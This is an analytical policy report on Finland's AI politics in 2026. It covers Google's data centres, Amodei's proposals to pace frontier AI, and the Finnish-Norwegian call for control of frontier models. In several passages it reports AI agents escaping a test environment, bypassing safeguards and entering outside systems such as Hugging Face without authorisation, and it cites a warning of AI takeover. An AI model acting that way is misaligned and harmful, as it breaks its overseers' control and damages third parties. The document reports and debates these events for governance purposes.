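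A Finnish authority delayed Google before any American one did. On 6 October the licensing and supervision agency told Google's subsidiary to stop clearing land at Muhos and Kajaani until the environmental assessments were complete. Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Viranomainen pysäyttää Googlen datakeskusten rakennustyöt* explains that this was a formal request, which the agency could follow with compulsory measures and a fine. Contractors had already felled about 250,000 trees at Muhos, according to Antena 3's *Google a fost obligat să oprească lucrările la centrele de date*, and more than 96,000 people had signed a petition for a data-centre tax and tighter controls. Google maintained that it had acted in good faith. On 14 October it announced that it would resume work only after the assessments were complete (Rahko, 2026, *Google ilmoittaa jatkavansa töitä Muhoksella ja Kajaanissa vasta ympäristövaikutusten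 arvioinnin valmistuttua*). The environment minister, Sari Multala, expects delays.

### Valtonen on capacity, competition and control

The foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, had explained her wider thinking in London on 3 September, six days before Google's announcement, in a speech on whether Europe can compete in AI (Chatham House, 2026). Valtonen once worked as an AI programmer and wrote her master's thesis on a neural network. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, she grouped her proposals under capacity, competition and control.

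Valtonen used "capacity" to mean treating computing power as a matter of security of supply. Finland keeps reserves of grain, fuel and medicine, and Helsinki has underground shelters for more people than live in the city. She acknowledged that computing power can't be stored like grain, because machines age and depend on networks and staff. But a government can still ask where it comes from, who controls it and what happens if access ends, as it can with other supplies. Valtonen wants European countries to work out which computing they cannot do without, agree on what must stay available in a crisis, build systems that work together, and rehearse before they need them. Under her proposal, close allies, including Britain, would share the capacity.

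None of this requires Europe to join the frontier race, and Valtonen saw neither the appetite nor the money for it. She said Meta would spend about $125 billion on chips in 2026, more than Britain or Germany spent on defence in 2025, and was still struggling to catch up. She expects AI to become a commodity like electricity, so that a country can prosper by using it well, provided it has enough capacity of its own to avoid depending on the winner of the race. She also suggested that Europe's caution might eventually prove a successful strategy.

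Her reasoning about the money is hard to fault. The comparison with electricity is weaker, at least for now, because Anthropic released Mythos only to vetted customers, and nobody sells electricity that way. She also thought the danger of losing access should not be overestimated, because a supplier that cuts customers off will lose them to competitors if the customers can take their data with them. This is true when a supplier acts on its own, but after a government order like the one in June, customers who moved to another American company would still be exposed to the next order. It is also unclear how her position fits with the interest in building frontier models that Finland expressed to Canada in April.

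On competition, Valtonen argued that Europe has enough money, engineers and ideas but moves them around too little. She would cut red tape, remove barriers to market entry, encourage cross-border investment and use public procurement more boldly. She also proposed a "life account", which would let people take their social security, savings and skills records from one country to another. In her view, Europe needs many centres of excellence rather than one Silicon Valley, and governments should not choose which company wins. A state that bids for a gigafactory and invests in defence AI does choose to some extent, though it might argue that defence and public computing are special cases.

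Valtonen defined control as the ability to test AI systems, notice when something goes wrong, and recover. Her example was a model that had reportedly hacked its way out of a test environment that summer, pursuing its assigned goal further than its designers expected. She thought this called for existing principles, such as those of the UN Charter, and enough technical skill to uphold them, rather than a new legal philosophy. In practice, that would mean an international network in which companies, safety institutes, security authorities and independent researchers examine advanced models, look for vulnerabilities and warn one another early.

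The network could build on a proposal by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would start in the United States. Valtonen would not wait for universal agreement, and wanted "a network rather than a bureaucracy". Much of this would cost little and could begin quickly. But the network's members would depend on developers for access, as the safety institutes already do, and a warning would not oblige anyone to stop. Eighteen days later, Finland's president asked for something with more authority.

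### Stubb at Slush

In November 2026, at the Slush technology conference in Helsinki, Stubb said that Finland could become a great power in AI infrastructure because it offered perhaps the strongest combination of clean energy, Nokia's networks, critical minerals and quantum technology. He said the country had about 50 data centres and 150 more in planning, and that each new one would make Finland more attractive to the next company. According to ETN (2026), a Finnish technology news site, he thought Google's investment might eventually triple, which would bring it to €39 billion.

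In the same conversation, Stubb said he had at first been sceptical of the EU's AI rules but now saw them more favourably, because AI raised problems of cybersecurity, economic security and upheaval at work that companies could not handle alone. He called AI possibly the riskiest technology in history, counting autonomous weapons, and expected some form of AGI within five to ten years. He said governments would have to coordinate, and eventually the EU, the United States and China would have to work together. At the time, the European Commission was trying to reduce the rules' burden on companies with a package of amendments.

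Finland's president is enthusiastic about data centres but worried about the models that run in them. These views are compatible, just as a country can host an airport and want strict aviation rules. But the data centres give Finland a financial interest in continued frontier development, and probably help explain why he prefers cooperation to a slowdown.

### Criticism at home

Stubb also told the Slush audience that with data centres "more is more", and dismissed criticism of them as resistance to change. Politicians from the opposition Left Alliance quickly criticised the speech. Li Andersson, a member of the European Parliament, called it astonishingly naive, according to Kansan Uutiset's *Mitä hyötyä Suomelle syntyy toimimisesta datavarastona*. She was visiting Ireland, where data centres use almost a quarter of the electricity, and Irish researchers had told her that the centres crowd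 out other building. She wants Finland to set firm conditions and upper limits on data centre investments.

Both sides can use the best available forecast to support their case. VTT, the state research institute, expects Finland's data-centre capacity to grow from 450 megawatts to between 2,000 and 3,400 by the end of 2030. The data centres would then use 12 to 19 per cent of the country's electricity, up from two or three per cent. Investment would total €16.5–32 billion, excluding the computers, and construction would provide 34,000 to 66,000 person-years of work. The industry published these estimates in the Finnish Data Center Association's *Arvio datakeskusten rakentamisesta, investoinneista, työllisyysvaikutuksesta ja sähkönkulutuksesta* (2026), which puts permanent jobs at only 3,500 to 6,000. Google promises more jobs than that from its four sites alone, because it also counts work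 at suppliers, shops and restaurants.

Tax receipts from data centres have been small. *Energiateollisuus turhautui datakeskus-veivaukseen* (Nykänen, 2026) reports that the 37 centres operating in 2024 paid a total of €7.7 million in corporate tax, according to the head of the tax administration. VTT calculates that one new 100-megawatt centre would bring the state €146 million in tax revenue of all kinds, not just corporate tax.

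The finance ministry considers the economic benefits of data centres slight for the amount of electricity they use. Risto Siilasmaa, a former chairman of Nokia, fears that they will take clean power from more useful investments. The energy industry replies that demand from data centres gets new wind farms built. Both could be right at different times, since a data centre may need power before new wind farms are ready.

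The government has been inconsistent in its support for data centres. It decided to end their electricity tax relief in July 2026, because it had dropped a planned tax rise on sweets and needed the revenue. It then promised data centres a new subsidy, but delayed it when the coalition parties could not agree on the details.

Prime Minister Petteri Orpo's adviser seems to have been unimpressed as well. In April Orpo had asked Arto Tenhunen, a business executive, to find ways to speed up the use of AI in public services. Tenhunen handed in the final report in October, but the government did not publish it. According to Demokraatti's *HS* (2026), the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat obtained a copy and found that it criticised earlier digital projects, current AI policy and the data-centre investments. Orpo's office denied shelving the report. A senior official there said that it was unfinished but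 would not say what was missing, and said that he had not yet had time to read all of it.

Several critics who agree on little else, including Andersson, complain that Finland has no overall plan. The parliamentary group of Orpo's conservative party came close to saying the same in June, when it called for a national strategy for computing and data centres (Kokoomuksen eduskuntaryhmä, 2026). It also wanted large new centres to bring their own clean electricity generation.

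The Greens complain that responsibility for AI is scattered across many ministries. On 16 October, several months before a general election, they published 14 proposals in Vihreät's *Ihminen ensin* (2026). Their main economic worry is that AI could replace workers faster than new jobs appear, which would reduce tax revenue while more people need help. Income taxes and compulsory social contributions provide about 65 per cent of the revenue that funds the welfare state, so the Greens want to reform taxation before this happens. They would also give people the right to use services without AI, and would let computers grant benefits automatically but require a human to decide any refusal. The Greens regard AI that escapes human control as a real threat to humanity's existence and support international regulation. This position is close to Stubb's on frontier models, but they differ from him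 on data centres.

Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, has a different objection, which is that Finnish companies are among the EU's quickest to adopt AI but this has not yet produced enough growth. Sitra (2026) argues that most of the value arises where companies train models, build infrastructure and expand new applications, and that a country which only uses AI leaves those profits to others. It therefore wants a national programme, investment in a gigafactory and specialisation in fields where Finland is already strong, such as health technology, defence and quantum computing. A company can easily buy an AI tool without having a strategy for it, so the finding about adoption does not necessarily contradict the 11 per cent in the OP Pohjola survey.

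Sitra's argument is also a problem for Valtonen. If the profits go mainly to those who build AI, a country that stays out of the frontier race and uses models well may be secure but grow slowly. A gigafactory would help only if Finnish companies used it to build things they could sell.

### Hosting and dependence

Andersson believes that hosting American companies makes Finland more dependent on them. Stubb considers some dependence unavoidable. *Лидеры Финляндии и Нидерландов призвали создать центр управления ИИ* (Karataş, Asan and Keskin, 2026) reports that he said in July it would be an illusion to think Europe could give up American technology entirely. At Slush he recommended spreading the risks and pointed out that others depend on Finland too. He estimated that the Finnish company Bluefors has 75 per cent of the market for the machines that cool quantum computers.

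Valtonen's questions have fairly clear answers for a Google data centre in Muhos. The technology would come from abroad, and Google would control it under American law. If access ended, Finland could not log in to the computers. It could cut off their electricity, but it could not make them run a hospital's software. In June, a Finnish customer would have lost Fable 5 even if the model had been running in Finland.

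The public sector faces the same obstacle on a smaller scale. In June the finance ministry's top civil servant, Juha Majanen, proposed running public services on whichever AI model was best at the time, inside a Finnish cloud. Teemu Roos, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, objected in Demokraatti's *Tutkija kansliapäällikön tekoäly-hallintohaaveista* (2026) that American developers treat their models as trade secrets and won't readily put them where Finns could inspect them. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models with a promise to keep the data in Europe, but Roos doubts that an American company's promise would be enough in every situation.

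The case for hosting is that it makes the dependence mutual. With €13 billion in Finnish sites, Google would have a reason to argue in Washington against measures that harmed Finland. Leicht's version of this bargain would also have secured the host's access to new models. Google has promised wind power, a battery, grid upgrades and money for education and nature. Press accounts of the deal do not mention guaranteed access to Google's models or computing power reserved for Finland in a crisis.

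Finland is also too small a host to have much leverage over frontier development. Even 3.4 gigawatts, VTT's upper estimate for the whole country in 2030, is well under half of the nine gigawatts projected for that year's largest AI system. Hosting therefore looks like a reasonable way to earn money but seems unlikely to make Finland independent. As it stands, the deal probably deepens Finland's dependence somewhat, because it commits up to half of a nuclear plant's output to one foreign company until 2049. LUMI and a gigafactory would do more for security of supply, even with foreign processors, because Finland and its EU partners would decide who used the facilities.

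The government may soon be better placed to ask for terms. A bill on foreign investment would require an advance permit for every data centre above 100 megawatts, and for smaller ones if their work involves AI or quantum technology. According to ERR's *Soome kaitsepolitsei hoiatab andmekeskustega seotud julgeolekuohtude eest*, the security service is worried that Russia and China might use Finnish data centres to spy or to get round restrictions on chips. An American company would be much less likely to raise these concerns, but it might still be willing to reserve some computing power for Finland in return for a quick permit.

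## September 2026: company heads ask for a slower pace and governments answer

On 12 September 2026, three days after Google announced its new data centres in Finland, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of Google's main competitors, asked the whole AI industry to start slowing down. AI workers had already begun the debate. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, reports that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed an open letter that summer. They wanted the option to slow down later, so they asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

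### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for a slower pace. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. He writes that this has drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second is that during the summer, AI agents from OpenAI entered outside systems that nobody had asked them to enter, as did agents from other companies, including Anthropic, in less serious cases. He fears that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

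He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how capable systems go wrong. Today's models are worth studying, and an extra year or two of that work before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

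- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts, for example from the evaluation group METR, work inside each company with access like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
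- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and he expects progress to still seem fast. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight says companies might restrict the amount of compute used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Companies could also agree on capability thresholds. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate would have to pass agreed safety checks before its developer took it further.

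*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express by the policy specialist Aditya Sinha, describes four levels of ambition for global coordination. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and the highest is a full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely. One of the levels in between is a "speed limit" on self-improvement, modelled on the American and Soviet agreements that capped nuclear missiles. Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. This is a good objection. A speed limit would therefore need evaluators inside Chinese companies as well as American ones, or some technical substitute for them.

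Amodei's important condition is that democracies must keep their lead over China "as large as possible". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists what he wants done to protect that lead: no sales of advanced chips to China, a crackdown on smuggling, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's model).

Slowing down may be more compatible with staying as far ahead as possible than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from. Limits on compute or automated research would still shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.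 If that is right, Washington could regulate its own companies without waiting for a treaty with Beijing, and an ally that wanted slower development would need to persuade only the United States.

### Pacing, a conditional pause and a ban

Under pacing, developers keep building more capable models, but more slowly. A conditional pause stops frontier development until a stated condition is met, such as better security. A ban forbids a kind of AI outright. For example, the draft agreement for middle powers would ban superintelligence.

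The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used, has proposed that the United States and China stop frontier research for a couple of years while the industry builds safeguards, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. The plan includes ways to keep China and other countries from cheating, so a frontier laboratory shared by middle powers would presumably have to stop too. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has also called for a pause until security and alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) are much better. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months at the present pace.

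Pacing wins support more easily than a pause but is harder to define. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". A government cannot enforce a limit on the rate of progress without a way to measure it. It could instead limit compute, which is easier to count, but Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on inputs.

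ChinaTalk points out that holding a finished model back for safety tests does not count as pacing, because capabilities can keep growing inside the company. Most of what a middle power could demand through market access would likewise delay release without pacing development. A developer could comply with a European rule on pre-deployment testing and still use the untested model to build the next one.

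### What the other company heads endorsed

By the evening of 12 September the heads of three other leading developers had publicly backed Amodei, though they had not agreed to the same things. Sam Altman of OpenAI went furthest. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reports that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and wrote that OpenAI too would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, wrote only "Dario is right."

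Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path but that the details needed work. He connected it with his company's proposal for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, had wanted to build on the same proposal nine days earlier.

Only Altman added a specific commitment, and it concerned evaluators rather than speed. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that the others endorsed "variations" of the plan. Musk's support is the hardest to interpret because, according to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called President Trump in August and blocked a plan for the industry to regulate itself, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories.

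American competition law gives the companies a respectable reason for not promising more. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement. If the court saw it as a bare restriction on output, it would probably not consider the safety argument. Companies could more safely fund research together while each set its own timetable, but that would not bind any of them to slow down. Amodei therefore asked for government mediation or a waiver, and wrote that regulation covering every American frontier company would be most effective.

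### How governments answered

Amodei's plan thus depended heavily on the American government, and President Trump rejected it within days. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which Trump said the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins". He also called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

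David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, argued that the leading companies did not need permission to slow down and that legal liability already gave them a reason to be careful. Sinha replies that the agents harmed third parties, not OpenAI's customers, so customers switching to other companies would not correct the problem. He accepts that liability is the right tool for such harm, but it works only after the harm is done. It works even less well across borders, because a Norwegian hospital harmed by an American company's agents might have to sue in California.

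The Chinese response was also hostile. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The accusation about curbing China's AI development is fair, given Amodei's proposals on chips and distillation.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was much more receptive. In an interview published on 16 September, he said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He found it thought-provoking that the leaders of three of the largest American AI companies were now warning about their own businesses. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he was in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political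 response and was ready to discuss it at the UN General Assembly the following week.

Norway could stop a Norwegian arms company immediately, but it has no such authority over OpenAI, so Støre had to telephone other leaders. He said governments had a particular responsibility for safety, but he did not ask the companies to slow down. His example of that responsibility was protecting the digital systems on which society depends, which Norway can do by itself.

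No government seems to have officially asked for a slowdown before the Finnish and Norwegian call of 21 September, though company heads, employees and researchers had. This is slightly odd, since governments usually want more restraint than the industry they regulate, but a government that asked for a slowdown would have been opposing Trump on a matter he had just settled in public.

### Why a smaller state might want a slower pace, or not

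A small state's best reason to want slower development is that its institutions are slow. If models came out less often, bodies such as the EU's cybersecurity agency, which waited months for Mythos 5, would have a better chance of testing the model people were using. Parliaments would also have more time to adapt schools, labour law and taxes.

A slowdown would delay some of AI's benefits. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, say it could postpone new cures for disease and abundant robotic labour, but they still want the United States to prepare in case it needs to slow down. Semafor's writer expects current capabilities to drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today. Finland, which seems to have made little use so far of the models it can already buy, would therefore probably lose less than countries that have used them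 more. But a delay in discovering new drugs would harm Finnish patients who need them as much as Californian ones.

A slowdown could also lock in the current leaders. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that regulation would burden new companies more than established ones such as Anthropic. Sinha, who places India third in AI, sees the same danger for countries. He writes that every measure in the essay for slowing China would also slow anyone else, and that a rule requiring certificates for capable models would freeze the ranking on the day it took effect.

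How a slowdown would affect developers that are behind depends on the rule. If every developer had to advance at the same limited rate, those behind would stay behind. If the rule applied only above a capability threshold, a Canadian or European developer could catch up to that threshold while the leaders waited there for safety checks. A middle power that wants its own AI industry should therefore prefer thresholds to a general speed limit, and ask for help paying for the checks.

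Finland should also care who evaluates AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its head, proposed new rules for it. Sinha observes that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas the proposed AI evaluators would work under contract to the companies they examine. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Almost all frontier developers in democratic countries are American, so democratic coordination could easily become an arrangement between a few American companies and Washington, leaving everyone else without a say in the rules for the products they buy.

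### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and said he would extend the delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, gives these details and adds that METR had recently estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

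In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that accompanied the announcement, Amodei (2026) again rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" and proposes principles for legislation, including mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities, and Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

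Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before the essay. The blogger still believes that Anthropic did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will pull its competitors towards safer practice, but thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company at the front also pulls them towards superintelligence. thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

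## 21 September 2026: the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI

The idea for a joint appeal came up at a dinner in Rovaniemi, in Finnish Lapland, where European leaders had met to discuss the Arctic. This was about a week before the launch and days after Amodei's first essay. According to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026), Støre and Stubb agreed there to lead the effort, and a hectic week of calls to governments around the world followed. They wanted to collect as many names as possible during the leaders' week of the UN General Assembly in New York.

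Støre recruited Canada by text message. He says Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal article by Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), reports the exchange. Støre then flew to Canada for talks with Carney. He also spoke to Guterres, who welcomed the plan.

Stubb's office published his programme for the week on 10 September. The Office of the President of Finland's *President Stubb to attend the UN General Assembly in New York* (2026) mentions a discussion on AI that he would chair with Kenya's president, William Ruto, but does not mention the call. The call therefore seems to have gone from an idea to an international text in about seven days. That is very fast for diplomacy, and it helps explain why the text leaves so much open, since twenty governments could hardly have agreed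 in a week on what makes a model dangerous.

### The text and its three demands

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026), the official English version, begins with AI's benefits, then says that capable systems have recently bypassed testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without authorisation. It cites scientists and executives who warn that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks, and states that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." The signatories also welcome "recently launched initiatives" on these risks but name none, so supporters of Amodei's plan, Hassabis's standards body or a French proposal could each assume that the leaders meant theirs.

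Stubb described the dangers more broadly than the call does. DC News' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* retells his interview with Politico, in which he named biological weapons designed with AI, cyberattacks by autonomous agents, and robots that can kill without a human command. He said that neither he nor Støre was predicting doom. Of these three dangers, the call describes only incidents involving cyberattacks by autonomous agents, though its demand that people use AI in line with international law could cover the other two.

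The leaders want companies to write transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. A developer that complied would explain how it decides that a model is safe.

"Mandatory" is an odd word here, because a company can drop a rule it writes for itself. Only a government can make a test compulsory, and the call does not propose that any government pass such a law. It also does not specify which companies it covers, who decides whether an evaluator is qualified, who pays, whether "sufficient access" means access to the model's inner workings or just its answers, or what should happen when a model fails a test. Støre told the news agency NTB that companies must be able to stop dangerous development and raise the alarm, but the text doesn't mention stopping development.

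Testing before deployment may also come too late. Politico connected the call with an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Reporter.gr, a Greek news site with a longer version of the Wall Street Journal story, the attack came from models OpenAI was testing internally. OpenAI had not yet deployed them, so a duty to test before deployment would not by itself have prevented the attack. A better rule would require checks before a developer lets a new model act on its own inside the company. The phrase "transparent safety protocols" could include such checks, but a company could satisfy it without them.

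**Governments and regional organisations.** The second demand is that governments should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation".

The signatories could begin most of this without asking Washington or Beijing. The European Commission already has its code of practice for general-purpose models, and Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore cooperate in the network of safety institutes. The signatories could agree on a common form for incident reports and require any developer that sells in their markets to fill it in. The call does not define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting one or specify who may read the reports. Developers will probably raise the question of access first, because a report on an unrepaired flaw is useful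 to attackers and many officials across 20 governments could leak it.

Giving countries access to evaluate frontier models would cost money. Kenya or Moldova would need specialists, computing power and the developer's consent, and the call mentions no fund. It does promise to address the risks without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. That gap was the main concern of most delegations in Geneva in July, and Ruto and South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, would probably have found it harder to sign without the promise.

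Finally, the leaders ask UN member states to build on existing international mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution" that can "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The word "explore" requires very little, since a government could comply by attending a meeting about it. The three functions would require much more. To set standards, states would have to agree on which tests count. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres, or just publishing a method that others may use. Convening states means calling a meeting, and the text gives that meeting no power to decide anything. The call also relies on thresholds but doesn't name any. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised in Seoul in May 2024 to work some out, but 28 months later none had been agreed.

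Both the organisers and the press made this demand sound stronger than it is. In the announcement by Tasavallan presidentti, Stubb encourages UN members to act so that the world will have such institutions, but the announcement omits that the call is to explore them. An NTB summary in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) describes the new body as summoning states that cross the limits, rather like a court. In the English text, the thresholds concern capability, and when a model crosses one, states meet to discuss it.

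### What a signature commits a leader to

The call is not binding. Hindustan Times notes that the call does not create an agency or a compulsory testing regime, and that governments would still have to negotiate the details. It also sets no deadline, budget or date for a follow-up meeting. Stubb did later travel to Oslo, where he and Støre planned to discuss the next steps, according to MTV Uutiset's *Presidentti Stubb vierailee Norjassa*.

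On the day of the launch, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes. He partly accepted the objection but said governments had little choice except to use every diplomatic and political tool they had, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the leading research. This is a fair answer for a government with no authority over those companies, though it leaves open how much the signatories would give up to get their way. Nick Moës, who heads the nonprofit The Future Society, said statements would have to be followed by diplomatic, political and financial capital, according to Finance.ua's *20 країн вимагають створити глобальний регулятор штучного інтелекту*, which relays an NBC News report. Aguirre (2026) welcomed the week's calls in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, but asked for practical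 solutions.

Canada's position was uncertain within two days. Carney had signed the call and proposed a "technology stability" body to set norms and constraints. But when reporters in Ottawa asked his AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether Canada was taking a leading role, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation, including planned rules on chatbots. He did claim a "very leading" role for Canada in funding research, citing its C$150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). That money is useful, and Bengio's laboratory may need it more than another declaration, but it would not give an evaluator access to an American company.

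### Who signed and who did not

The call launched with 22 signatories, made up of 21 leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. Two were from Finland, Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo. Some reports wrongly counted the 22 leaders as 22 states.

| Region | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Finland (president and prime minister), Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia |
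| Rest of Europe | Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Moldova, and the European Commission |
| Middle East and Turkey | United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Turkey |
| Central Asia | Kazakhstan |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia-Pacific | Australia, Singapore |
| North America | Canada |

More than half of the countries are European, and Finland and Norway know many of the others well from earlier diplomacy. The Emirates, Bahrain and Turkey signed through their foreign ministers, which leaves their heads of state some room to distance themselves from the call. Only eight of the EU's 27 members signed. Von der Leyen's signature adds the European Commission, which proposes EU law, but does not commit the other 19 governments.

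The United States and China are the most important countries that did not sign. Britain, France, Italy, Poland, Japan and South Korea did not sign either, nor did any country in Latin America or South Asia, including Brazil and India. Even in the organisers' region, Sweden and Lithuania did not join.

France's absence is the oddest. Zeff and colleagues report that at about the time of Støre's text message, Macron was discussing AI regulation with Carney on the French islands of Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, off Newfoundland. The French government was also asking the UN Security Council to take up AI and security. France held the presidency of the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies, and Støre said France was working on ideas for taking the matter further. Macron may have preferred a French initiative to a Nordic one.

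The signatories hold some of the leverage that middle powers have over AI, but much of it lies with countries that did not sign. The Netherlands, which makes chipmaking machines, signed, as did Canada and Norway, which have energy, and Germany, which has industrial data. South Korea, which makes memory chips, Japan, which makes semiconductor equipment, and Britain, which has a testing institute, did not. The 20 signatories have roughly 490 million people, about six per cent of the world's population. That is far below the 20 per cent that the draft superintelligence agreement calls for before members begin restricting trade. The September call threatens no restrictions, so it needs fewer members, but this also gives other governments little reason to worry about staying out.

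### Compete, cooperate and a third verb

Stubb's remark about three options exists in several versions, and they disagree about the third.

| Version | Third option | In English | His preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish announcement, 21 September | *vetäytyä* | withdraw, pull back | Cooperation is the right option |
| Norwegian announcement, 21 September | *bremse utviklingen* | slow development | For him, cooperation is the best way forward |
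| UN speech, 22 September, in a Romanian report | *încetini progresul* | slow progress | For him, cooperation is the way forward |

The Norwegian wording comes from the press release that Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen quote. The Romanian comes from Calea Europeană's *Stubb pledează la ONU pentru "plurilateralism" și un "nou moment San Francisco"*, a detailed account of the speech to the General Assembly. The two match almost sentence for sentence. The Finnish version also counts AI among humanity's greatest technological changes, while the other two call it the most important technology in human history. Most likely, Stubb's original remark, probably in English, was about slowing down, and his office translated it loosely for Finnish readers.

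The verb in Stubb's third option matters. Few people have proposed that Finland withdraw from AI, so a president who rejects withdrawal upsets almost nobody. But by the time of the launch, the heads of several leading American developers had endorsed some form of slowdown. If Stubb's third option was to slow down, he was declining to endorse their request, which Amodei had published nine days earlier.

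It is less clear how firmly Stubb was rejecting a slowdown. He presents cooperation and a slowdown as alternatives, but governments could cooperate to slow down, as Miailhe wants. An international slowdown would need more cooperation than anything in the September call. Stubb may have meant that a slowdown is the wrong goal, or that a slowdown without common rules would fail because whoever kept going would win. On the second reading, cooperation has to come first and the pace can be settled later. That reading fits the rest of what he and Støre said that week somewhat better.

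### A condition on pace

The text does not ask for a slowdown or a pause. Enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek account of the Politico interview, reports that the signatories wanted to concentrate on managing the risks. Yet the announcement that contains Stubb's three options also includes Støre's condition that the most advanced models develop at a speed that lets people keep control. Stubb's office published this condition as part of a joint initiative, so it is reasonable to read it as Finland's position too.

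Finland does not ask developers to slow down now, but it has accepted a principle that could require them to. It would have no complaint about speed if independent tests showed that developers could control their models at the present pace. If the tests showed that they could not, Stubb would find it hard to defend continuing at that pace. The meeting of states in the third demand would be the natural place to discuss this.

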